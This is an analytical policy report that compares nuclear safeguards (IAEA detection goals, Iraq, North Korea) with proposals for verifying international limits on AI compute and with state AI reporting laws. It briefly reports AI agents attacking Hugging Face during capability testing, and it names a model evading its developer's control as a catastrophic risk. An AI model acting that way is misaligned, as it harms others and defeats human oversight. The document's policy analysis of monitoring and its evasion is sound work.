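| Adequate (SALT II) | Evasion large enough to pose a significant risk | In time to prepare a response | A sufficient response, mainly military |
| Effective (INF Treaty) | Any militarily significant violation | In time to respond effectively | Denying the violator the benefit |
| Timely warning (1978 Act) | Any diversion of the material | Well before the state could make a bomb | Not specified, but presumably stopping the bomb |

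The dispute over timely warning was about whether to judge it on technical grounds alone or on political grounds as well. The technical test compares how long detection takes with how long it takes to make a bomb. Separated plutonium nearly always fails this test, because a well-prepared state could make a bomb from it within weeks. If political judgment is allowed, officials may also consider how stable and trustworthy a country is, since an open democracy would probably show other signs before it decided to build a bomb.

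The executive branch preferred the broader reading. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that interpretation legally permissible in *B-219816*, an opinion for Senator John Glenn. It added that advance approvals deserve careful scrutiny when they involve reprocessing in a state without nuclear weapons or sending plutonium to one. Greenberg (2019) is much more critical in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, describing the history from 1978 to 1996 as "20 years of systematic dismantling".

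The political reading makes some sense, because a hostile dictatorship is more likely to commit a theft than a close ally is. But the United States gave some countries consent that would last for decades. An official who signs such an agreement can judge the present government, but not the one that will hold the plutonium 25 years later. How quickly plutonium can be made into a bomb will not have changed much by then, so it is a safer basis for a long-term agreement.

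### Eight kilograms and one month

The IAEA needs numbers to decide how often inspectors should visit a plant and how many containers they should open. It starts from the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb.

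Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The timeliness goal is how soon after a diversion inspectors should be able to detect it. The 2022 glossary still links the frequency of inspections to these goals, but its entries on quantities and times do not include the goals' values. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the values below from an earlier edition. The conversion times it cites are the same as those in the 2022 edition.

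| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium oxide, or unused fuel containing plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Suppose inspectors visit a store of plutonium metal every 30 days, and the state removes 8 kilograms the day after a visit. The bomb parts are ready between day 8 and day 11, but the inspectors don't return until day 30, at least 19 days too late. If the state chose a random day, the next visit would fall within ten days of the removal only one time in three, and a government planning a bomb is unlikely to choose at random.

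Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, found the conversion time realistic. By his reconstruction, workers at Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. He was puzzled that the timeliness goal was so much longer. He also pointed out that both periods are too short for diplomacy. Even if inspectors noticed a theft at once, ten days would not be enough for the agency's staff to report to its Board of Governors and the Board to report to the UN Security Council, let alone for anyone to pressure the state.

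Daily inspections would therefore leave almost all of the conversion time for a response, but for separated plutonium that is only about ten days. The surer remedy is to keep plutonium in spent fuel, where conversion takes months, or to bar states from holding separated plutonium at all. Like the consultants' plan of 1946, these measures restrict the dangerous activity instead of monitoring it more closely.

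The IAEA has several reasons for accepting the longer goal. Its conversion times assume a state that has already built every workshop, practised with dummy materials, and made and tested all the other parts of the bomb. They also leave out the time for transport and final assembly. A less prepared state would need longer, and inspectors might notice its preparations. The expert group that recommended the original figures in 1977 offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The agency accepts even longer goals in countries where it has found no sign of secret nuclear work. Finally, it aims to provide credible rather than absolute assurance, and to deter governments through the risk of early detection.

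The IAEA's current glossary also takes a broader approach to detection time. The earlier edition defined it as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, while the 2022 edition defines it as the time available to detect a step on the path to a bomb. If a state has to divert spent fuel, separate the plutonium in a hidden plant and then turn it into metal, inspectors have a chance to notice each step. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study that estimated that a small, crude separation plant would take four to six months to build, which gives inspectors far more time than the metalworking does.

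This is a good defence when the state still has most of the work of making a weapon ahead of it, but a weak one for plutonium metal, when little work remains. The agency's assumptions about preparation are pessimistic for most countries but fairly accurate for a government that has planned a diversion for years. Cochran adds that inspections happen less often than the goals call for because of limited resources and resistance from member states.

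### How many containers to open

A timely visit is no use if the inspectors open the wrong containers. The IAEA chooses the size of its sample with this formula:

n = N · (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers in the store, D is the fewest a thief would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft. The result, n, is the number of containers to check.

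Suppose the store has 200 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A thief has to empty four to get 8 kilograms. Inspectors must check 88 cans to have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one empty can, 32 for a 50 per cent chance, and 11 for a 20 per cent chance. The agency calls these probabilities high, medium and low.

Imperfect instruments lower the chance of detection. If a measurement detects an empty can only 80 per cent of the time, checking 88 cans gives about an 82 per cent chance of detection instead of 90 per cent. A clever thief would also avoid emptying any can, and could get the same 8 kilograms by taking 40 grams from each of the 200. Every can the inspectors chose would then be missing material, but they would have to notice a shortfall of only 2 per cent. The agency therefore combines quick checks of many containers with precise measurements of a few.

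The choice of significant quantity greatly affects how much inspectors have to check. According to Cochran, a technically advanced state could make a bomb as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, or slightly more so, from about 3 kilograms of plutonium, and a much smaller one from 1 kilogram. NRDC proposed cutting the significant quantity by a factor of about eight. In the example, a thief would then need only one can, and inspectors would have to check 180 of the 200 to keep a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

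Plants that handle plutonium as liquid or powder are harder still to monitor, because there are no cans to count. Inspectors compare what went in with what came out and what remains, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to the pipes. Suppose the typical error in a year's balance is 8 kilograms. To keep false alarms to at most one in a hundred balances, the agency can raise an alarm only when more than about 18.6 kilograms seem to be missing. A thief who takes 8 kilograms then has a 91 per cent chance of going unnoticed. For a 90 per cent chance of detection with the same false alarm rate, the typical error would have to fall to about 2.2 kilograms.

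Such errors are realistic. Cochran puts the usual difference at 0.5 to 1 per cent of what a plant processes. A pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 1 per cent plutonium, would have 4 to 8 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for each year, and some commercial plants are ten times larger. He concluded that a state with a large plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection. The agency also uses cameras and seals because accounting alone could miss losses of this size.

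### Iraq and North Korea

Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the reactors and fuel that Iraq had declared under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was building secret plants to enrich uranium, partly at the same research centre the inspectors visited. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the war and the Security Council gave inspectors sweeping powers to search.

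Iraq's agreement covered all its nuclear material, declared or not. The IAEA's inspectors had made no counting errors, but the agency had concentrated on checking what governments declared. In a routine inspection, its staff could go only to agreed points within a plant. Even if the sampling formula had required them to check all 200 containers, they would have had almost no chance of finding an undeclared plant.

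Iraq also nearly showed the weakness of the timeliness goals. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, its government began a crash programme to take highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and make a single bomb before inspectors could stop it. Bombing interrupted the work in January 1991. The agency did not learn of the plan until 1995.

The agency responded by trying to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 its Board approved a model for additional agreements that let inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice. Inspectors also began to wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse the particles they collected, because traces of uranium or plutonium can reveal undeclared work. These measures raise the chance of finding a secret plant, but a small centrifuge plant is still hard to find. According to an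 analysis that Cochran quotes, one able to make 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year might occupy only 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts.

In North Korea, the agency found the problem within months. The government declared in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1 per cent of a significant quantity, on a single occasion. Samples that inspectors took that year indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, so it might have had much more, but nobody could tell how much. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. Such an inspection goes beyond the routine visits and places covered by a country's agreement.

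North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. The agency's Board reported the country to the Security Council in April, so the inspectors and the Board had done their part in less than a year. In May the Council passed a resolution that urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. The following year North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about earlier work. The United States considered bombing the reactor, although this risked a war in which North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

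North Korea then froze its plutonium production under an October 1994 agreement, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The agreement collapsed in 2002 amid American accusations that North Korea had a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and separated the plutonium from the stored fuel. It tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006.

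The warning was early by any of the American standards. North Korea's test came about fourteen years after the first discrepancy and almost four years after it expelled the inspectors. More frequent visits would have added little to what other governments already knew. Those governments lacked a response that was both strong enough to stop the programme and safe enough to use. In Iraq, by contrast, the Security Council was willing after the war to have the weapons programme dismantled, by force if necessary, but before 1991 nobody outside the country knew how much there was to dismantle.

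### A test in four parts

The American standards, the agency's numbers and the two failures lead to a test with four parts:

1. **Significance:** how large a violation has to be before it matters, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a certain number of missiles.
2. **Probability:** how likely monitors are to detect a violation of that size, including one at a place nobody has declared.
3. **Timing:** how long before the harm they would detect it.
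4. **Response:** what somebody could and would still do in that time.

A regime has to pass all four, because a good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. Suppose inspectors visit the plutonium store every 30 days and have a 90 per cent chance of noticing a theft when they visit. If the theft happens on a random day, there is a one in three chance that they come within the ten days it takes to make the bomb parts. If governments then stop the bomb half the time, the regime prevents 15 per cent of such bombs, which is the interception rate for the whole chain.

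| Change | Share of bombs prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Inspectors never miss a theft when they visit | 17% |
| Inspectors visit every 15 days | 30% |
| Conversion takes at least 30 days | 45% |
| Conversion takes at least 30 days and governments always succeed | 90% |

Perfect instruments barely help because inspectors usually arrive too late to use them. The calculation also makes the first three rows look better than they should, since governments would have at most ten days to act and would probably succeed less than half the time.

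A lower threshold for significance catches smaller violations, but it also requires more measurements and produces more disputes like the one over the SS-25. A faster response makes later detection acceptable. The threshold is easiest to set when it can be based on physics, as it can for plutonium, and much harder to set in proposals to monitor the chips that train AI systems.

Inspectors have the least control over the response to a violation. The IAEA has numbers for quantities, times and the probability of detection, but its Board of Governors and the Security Council decide the response case by case. Governments could settle more of the response beforehand, for instance by agreeing that expelling inspectors automatically ends all deliveries of nuclear fuel. North Korea might have expelled inspectors even under such an agreement, but it would have known the consequences in advance.

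## Monitoring AI computing hardware under an international agreement

The four-part test from nuclear arms control is harder to apply to AI, since nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous system needs. Most proposals for verifying an international limit on AI still start with computing hardware, because inspectors can count chips.

### Why inspectors would watch chips

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute (computing power and the chips that supply it). Data and algorithms fit on a hard drive, and people can copy them without leaving a trace. Chips are harder to hide because training one of the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Each Nvidia H100, the chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement, draws 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them need 70 megawatts for the chips alone.

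AI chips also come from very few places. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. They would prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so their proposed agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

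*Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups verification methods by how much they require of the country being monitored. Some need little or no access, since satellites can detect the substations and waste heat of a large data centre, and intelligence agencies can recruit informants. Others need the country's approval, such as having inspectors read serial numbers or examine the records of a training run. A third group relies on rules about the hardware, such as a requirement that chips log their own activity.

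Each source of information has gaps. A satellite image shows the size of a building but not what the chips inside are computing. Electricity use can mislead because an aluminium smelter draws about as much power as a large data centre and could conceal one, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every smelter. Sales records may not cover chips that the first buyer resells. A whistleblower can reveal an unregistered site, but only if someone who works there is willing to talk.

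### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out an early scheme for verifying rules on training through the chips themselves. The rule might limit the size of a training run or forbid certain data. The scheme works as follows:

1. A group of governments follows each new AI chip from the factory to its owner and enters it in a directory.
2. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the AI model that is in its memory. It stores a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint of the copy.
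3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
5. The developer must supply the transcript that explains each hash. On computers that both sides trust, the inspectors' software repeats short stretches of the training and compares the results.
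6. A genuine transcript shows whether the run broke the rule.

Suppose a company uses 1,000 chips for a forbidden training run in March and claims the chips were training a weather model. In April, an inspector finds a hash on one of the chips. A true transcript of the training would reveal the violation, and a false one would have to produce the same hash. If the company refuses to supply a transcript, the inspectors treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would.

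The copies have to be made at random times because a company that knew when one was due could load a harmless model just beforehand. Repeating the training on trusted computers protects trade secrets because the inspectors don't need to see the data to learn whether the transcript passed.

The fifth step is the weakest, because researchers had already found ways to fake transcripts in an easier version of the problem, and Shavit left a secure method to future work. Another difficulty is that companies use the same chips for other heavy computing, such as climate models. Until inspectors can reliably tell the difference, some chips have to be exempt, and the scheme guarantees nothing about those.

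Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors aim to catch a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. That may be soon enough if the company skipped a safety test, because the government can still order one. But it is too late if the model should never have been trained, because by then the company could have copied it undetectably, and Shavit notes that a finished model can run on ordinary graphics cards. To catch a run before it finishes, inspectors can sample chips continuously and look for runs a fraction of the forbidden size. They then have to check more chips, because a smaller run leaves evidence on fewer of them.

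### Three hundred checks

If a share v of the registered chips holds evidence of a violation, the chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − v)ⁿ. To find the evidence with probability p, inspectors need:

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − v)

If 1 per cent of the chips hold evidence, inspectors who check 299 chips have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, whether the register lists 100,000 chips or ten million. They need to check about 3,000 chips if 0.1 per cent hold evidence, and about 30,000 if 0.01 per cent do.

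The share of registered chips used in a run of a given size usually falls as the register grows, because the number of chips the run needs doesn't depend on how many are registered. A thousand chips are 1 per cent of 100,000 but 0.01 per cent of ten million. Shavit estimated that inspectors would need about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 checks a year per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. With 100 million chips, it would take more than 2,000 inspectors. A cheat gains little by using half as many chips for twice as long, because inspectors then have twice as long to find one of those chips.

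All this assumes that the register is complete. In the next table, 100,000 chips exist, 1,000 of them hold evidence of a forbidden run, and inspectors check 299 chips from the register.

| Chips with evidence that are missing from the register | Chance of finding the violation |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Half | 78% |
| Nine in ten | 26% |
| All | 0% |

In the case in the last row, inspectors could check every registered chip and still find no violation, just as the IAEA found Iraq's declared nuclear material in place.

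A count of production can at least show that chips are missing. If factories have made 100,000 chips and the register lists 99,000, somebody has to account for the other 1,000. The count does not show where they are, and it works poorly for chips sold before the register existed. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, which leaves an uncertainty of 900,000 chips.

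Shavit expects older chips to matter less as faster ones replace them. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. Their argument is stronger if the limit on training is fixed, because a thousand hidden chips can do just as much computing after the world buys ten million more.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of verification in their working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, to avoid depending on any one method. The paper covers uses of thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would use the layers to confirm both that each declared use is what the operator says it is and that nobody is using chips without declaring it.

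| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared use | Analysis methods need research; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Total activity exceeds what the operator declared | Sensors and trusted computers for the analysis have to be built and installed |
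| Whistleblowers | Staff report a violation | Little preparation needed, but few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Little preparation needed, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Already possible, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Taps and meters could in principle show a discrepancy while a run is still in progress, whereas a whistleblower might come forward on the first day or never. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheats could get past the chip and sensor layers until much more research is done. A government that needed assurance soon would therefore have to rely mainly on people, such as whistleblowers.

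If each of six independent layers had an even chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 98 per cent. Baker and colleagues intend each complete layer to deal with hidden chips as well as declared ones. But nobody can attach a tap or a meter to a chip they have not found, and older chips may have no useful security features. At a secret site with such chips, the evidence would probably have to come from the three layers that depend on people, which would reduce the chance of detection to 88 per cent. It would be lower still if the staff were too frightened to talk.

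Governments may also reject a monitoring method because it reveals too much. For example, a network tap that can read everything passing between chips could help a rival steal the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines five families of possible agreements and starts from the premise that an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which ran the study, says that an ideal scheme would show that a country follows the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. IAPS, a research institute that contributed, explains in its summary of the same title that the study's assumptions about technology and politics are deliberately pessimistic to make the conclusions more robust. This is sensible, because a regime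 between rivals has to work when at least one of them wants to cheat.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Some proposals use a compute threshold to decide which developers need close supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, recommends a treaty under which a network of AI Safety Institutes would oversee audits above the threshold. MIRI's draft instead bans large training runs. It presents its numbers as guesses, but they make it possible to apply the four-part test.

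The draft prohibits any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. Further training of existing models is limited to 10²³ operations. The 10²⁴ limit is slightly below the number of operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

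Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in one place or linked together would have to keep them in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 US dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Monitoring of how owners use the chips would rely on inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power meters. Many of these tools come from nuclear inspections, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the IAEA's methods for possible use on AI.

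The limit on unregistered chips makes violations easier to recognise, much as the 1946 plan would have done by banning national uranium mines. Inspectors who find 500 undeclared H100s in a warehouse don't have to prove what the chips were computing.

Inspectors learn of a problem in a declared run before training starts, if they understand the code and data, but to inspect a hidden run they first have to find the building. The second column below gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard that would be. The times are based on their assumption about how fast 16 H100s can train a model, and the last column shows a run a hundred times larger than the limit.

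| Hidden cluster | How hard to find | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | May be quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Difficult | 2 years | 200 years |

A thousand hidden chips could exceed the legal limit in 12 days, and nobody knows whether inspectors would find them. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same chips three years, which gives someone time to report them. The regime is therefore much stronger if danger begins far above the limit rather than just beyond it. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to leave a margin between the limit and the point where danger begins.

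Acting on a suspicion also takes time. A government that asks another for an explanation should get one within five days. If the answer doesn't satisfy it, it can request a challenge inspection. Once the agreement's Executive Council approves, the suspected country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In six days, 10,000 hidden chips could pass the legal limit five times over, but would complete only about 5 per cent of the larger run.

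Much of the monitoring needs no new technology. Governments already have sales records, police powers and satellites, and Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks. They expect it to take two to five years to develop chips secure enough for inspectors to monitor remotely. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to the data centres. If inspectors still couldn't tell whether the owners were complying, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

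This last rule connects the two halves of control unusually well, because an operator loses the use of the chips when monitoring fails, whereas in most regimes it gains time. But a broken sensor could also shut down a hospital's AI service, so governments would be under pressure to accept weak evidence.

### The same ability with fewer chips

Monitoring compute works only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level every year. To offer the same protection, the limit of 16 unregistered H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. They accept that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued, and they consider it wrong to monitor those even if it were possible.

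Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention might make a safe threshold too high within months.

Faster chips also shrink the necessary cluster. By Shavit's figures, ten H100s running at full speed for a year could supply all the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That would fit within MIRI's limit. GPT-3 is harmless by present standards, but the comparison shows how quickly a project that once took a large company can become feasible for a small office. Shavit also cites experiments suggesting that large-scale training may be possible on consumer chips with slow connections, though it would cost more and take longer.

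Shavit replies that the most capable models will probably still need large numbers of specialised chips, and that society most needs time to adapt to those models. This is a good argument for a regime that allows progress but is designed to give early notice of the newest systems. It doesn't support a ban meant to last decades, because the banned capability becomes cheaper every year.

MIRI proposes restricting the research as well. Its draft agreement would forbid work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on more efficient AI chips. Above 10²² operations, developers could use only techniques from an approved list. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors would interview researchers,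 track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

They concede that a few people with ordinary computers might escape notice, especially if they were working on an alternative to current methods. The chip limits can therefore hold for decades only if the research ban also holds, and ideas are much harder to monitor than chips. The ban could still slow progress considerably, since most researchers want a legal job and a chance to publish. If the yearly gain fell from a factor of three to a factor of 1.2, it would take about 15 years for the limit to shrink from 16 chips to one.

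### Training and ordinary use

MIRI's draft lets people continue to use existing AI services, so inspectors have to distinguish training from running a finished model. Scher and colleagues propose doing this partly by requiring slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data in training than in ordinary use, so slow connections would prevent training but still allow ordinary use. Inspectors can check the cables without reading any secret code. The method would fail if somebody learned to train large models over slow connections, which is one reason the draft also restricts research on such training.

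Some training already looks much like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and then learns from the attempts that succeeded. The model runs normally during these attempts, so inspectors might think they are seeing a busy AI service when the developer is collecting data for the next round of training.

A model can also cause harm after its training ends. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while OpenAI was testing their capabilities. An inspector looking for forbidden training could have visited the data centre that week and found no violation. An early enough ban might have prevented such a model from existing, but inspectors would have to monitor how people use models that already exist.

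Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that merely running existing AI systems would not obviously advance superintelligence much. They warned that once AI could automate much of its own development, an agreement would also have to control ordinary use, which would be more intrusive and might be impossible to verify. Their assumption about running AI systems looks weaker a year later, since Amodei's September 2026 essay cited AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason to slow down.

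### If a country breaks out

If an agreement lets a government keep its chips, the government can still break the agreement openly. If a country with 100,000 registered H100s expelled the inspectors, everyone would know at once, but the country could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. A state with a store of separated plutonium is in a similar position, because it has already done most of the slow work of building a weapon.

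Scher and colleagues acknowledge this objection. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other countries much longer to intervene. Scher and colleagues decided against destruction because people would lose the benefits of present AI. They also think monitoring and a credible threat of enforcement would be enough. Gathering the chips in known places also makes them easier to disable.

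Under the draft, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and first hand over or destroy its large clusters. Other governments would have plenty of warning only if the country followed this procedure, and a country that meant to race for superintelligence would have a strong reason not to. Scher and colleagues themselves point to North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger measures, such as installing switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips, or keeping the chips in third countries. A hardware switch would shorten the response from weeks to minutes, but engineers would first have to build one that the target country couldn't remove.

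### Who could order a halt

Shavit's scheme and the studies by Baker et al. and Harack et al. mainly address the monitoring half of control. Shavit stresses that the scheme depends on the inspected party's continuing consent. A government can fine or prosecute a company that refuses inspection, but a country's refusal serves only as a warning to other countries. Baker et al. do discuss tools that can enforce a rule as well as check compliance with it, such as some features built into chips, and they advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

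Under MIRI's draft agreement, the Coalition Technical Body, a staff of experts under a director-general, can order a pause if a monitored run shows worrying abilities. The government of the country where the run takes place must make the developer obey. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, ranks above the technical body.

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, can each prevent a monitored run from starting, because inspectors from both must approve it. Stopping activity later is harder, because any council member can veto the technical body's decisions, including an order to pause. A challenge inspection requires the consent of both countries, so on a plain reading either could block an inspection on its own territory. The council also needs consensus to find a violation, demand that a country give up chips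 or call for sanctions. The formal response to a suspected violation by either country therefore depends on that country's agreement.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting countries act alone. Both powers would keep gathering their own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learns. If there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, any member may take "Protective Actions", from sabotaging computers to bombing a data centre. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The council reviews the action afterwards, and the other members promise in advance not to treat a proportionate action as aggression.

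Scher and colleagues argue that such explicit threats deter violations and make the use of force less open to abuse. The threat is credible against a small country with a secret data centre, but much less so between the United States and China, because a government with nuclear weapons might retaliate regardless of what it had signed.

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with hotlines, declarations and joint tests of verification methods. These first stages would improve monitoring long before anyone had the power to order a halt abroad. Until then, a government that learned of a dangerous run in its own country could stop it only under its own laws.

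## Reporting duties, audits and enforcement powers over AI developers

Most laws for the largest AI developers require them to describe their precautions and report serious incidents, but few give anyone the power to stop a dangerous system. The European Union can demand that a developer withdraw a model from the EU market, while California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on fines. A White House accord, promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators, and an incident channel between the United States and China may provide more information, but they add no legal powers.

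### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models on the European market. It sets stricter duties for developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show how they comply, and the Code replaces "undue delay" with deadlines of two to fifteen days. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

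The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with yearly revenue above 500 million US dollars must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage, for instance because a model evades its developer's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including protection against theft, but an analysis by the California State Assembly points out that the bill sets no particular standards. A developer can therefore limit its obligations by promising little in its framework.

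New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses nearly the same definitions. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can make its own rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), no other American law had required this of AI developers.

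The voluntary arrangements all date from September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that President Trump and six technology companies had signed a White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court. Earlier that month, Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators, the first step of Amodei's plan, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to discuss AI incidents.

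The table compares the seven arrangements. The entries for the last three are partly inferences from what the parties announced.

| Regime | What it monitors | Who monitors | Who decides | What they may do | How soon | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents, risk assessments and, if necessary, the model itself | Developers and the AI Office | The Commission | Demand information, test models, require changes, have a model withdrawn, impose fines | Reports 2–15 days after awareness; no fixed time for a decision | Most purely internal use; military use |
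| California, SB 53 | Frameworks, risks from internal use, critical safety incidents | Developers and the Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general, then a court | Seek up to $1 million per violation | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Models at or below 10²⁶ operations |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Developers and the new state office | The office on rules; the state on penalties | Make rules, seek up to $1 million, then $3 million | 72 hours after a determination or sufficient facts | Models at or below 10²⁶ operations |
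| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus compliance with the framework | Developers, auditors and the state emergency agency | The attorney general, then a court | Seek up to $1 million, then $3 million | 72 hours after sufficient facts; yearly audits | Models at or below 10²⁶ operations |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls | Company staff and an external auditor | The company's board | Whatever the company permits | No legal deadline | Companies that did not sign |
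| Embedded evaluators | Work inside the company | Outside evaluators | The company | Warn and advise | Possibly the same day | Companies without evaluators |
| US–China channel | Incidents that one government tells the other about | The two governments | Each government at home | Warn and ask questions | When a government chooses to speak | Incidents that neither government reports |

Under the state laws, the developer is nearly always the first to see an incident. Outsiders may never hear of one that the company misses or hides, unless an employee reports it. California and Illinois give special whistleblower protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees in California would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

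The state laws cover more of what companies do before releasing a model than the EU's does. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change.

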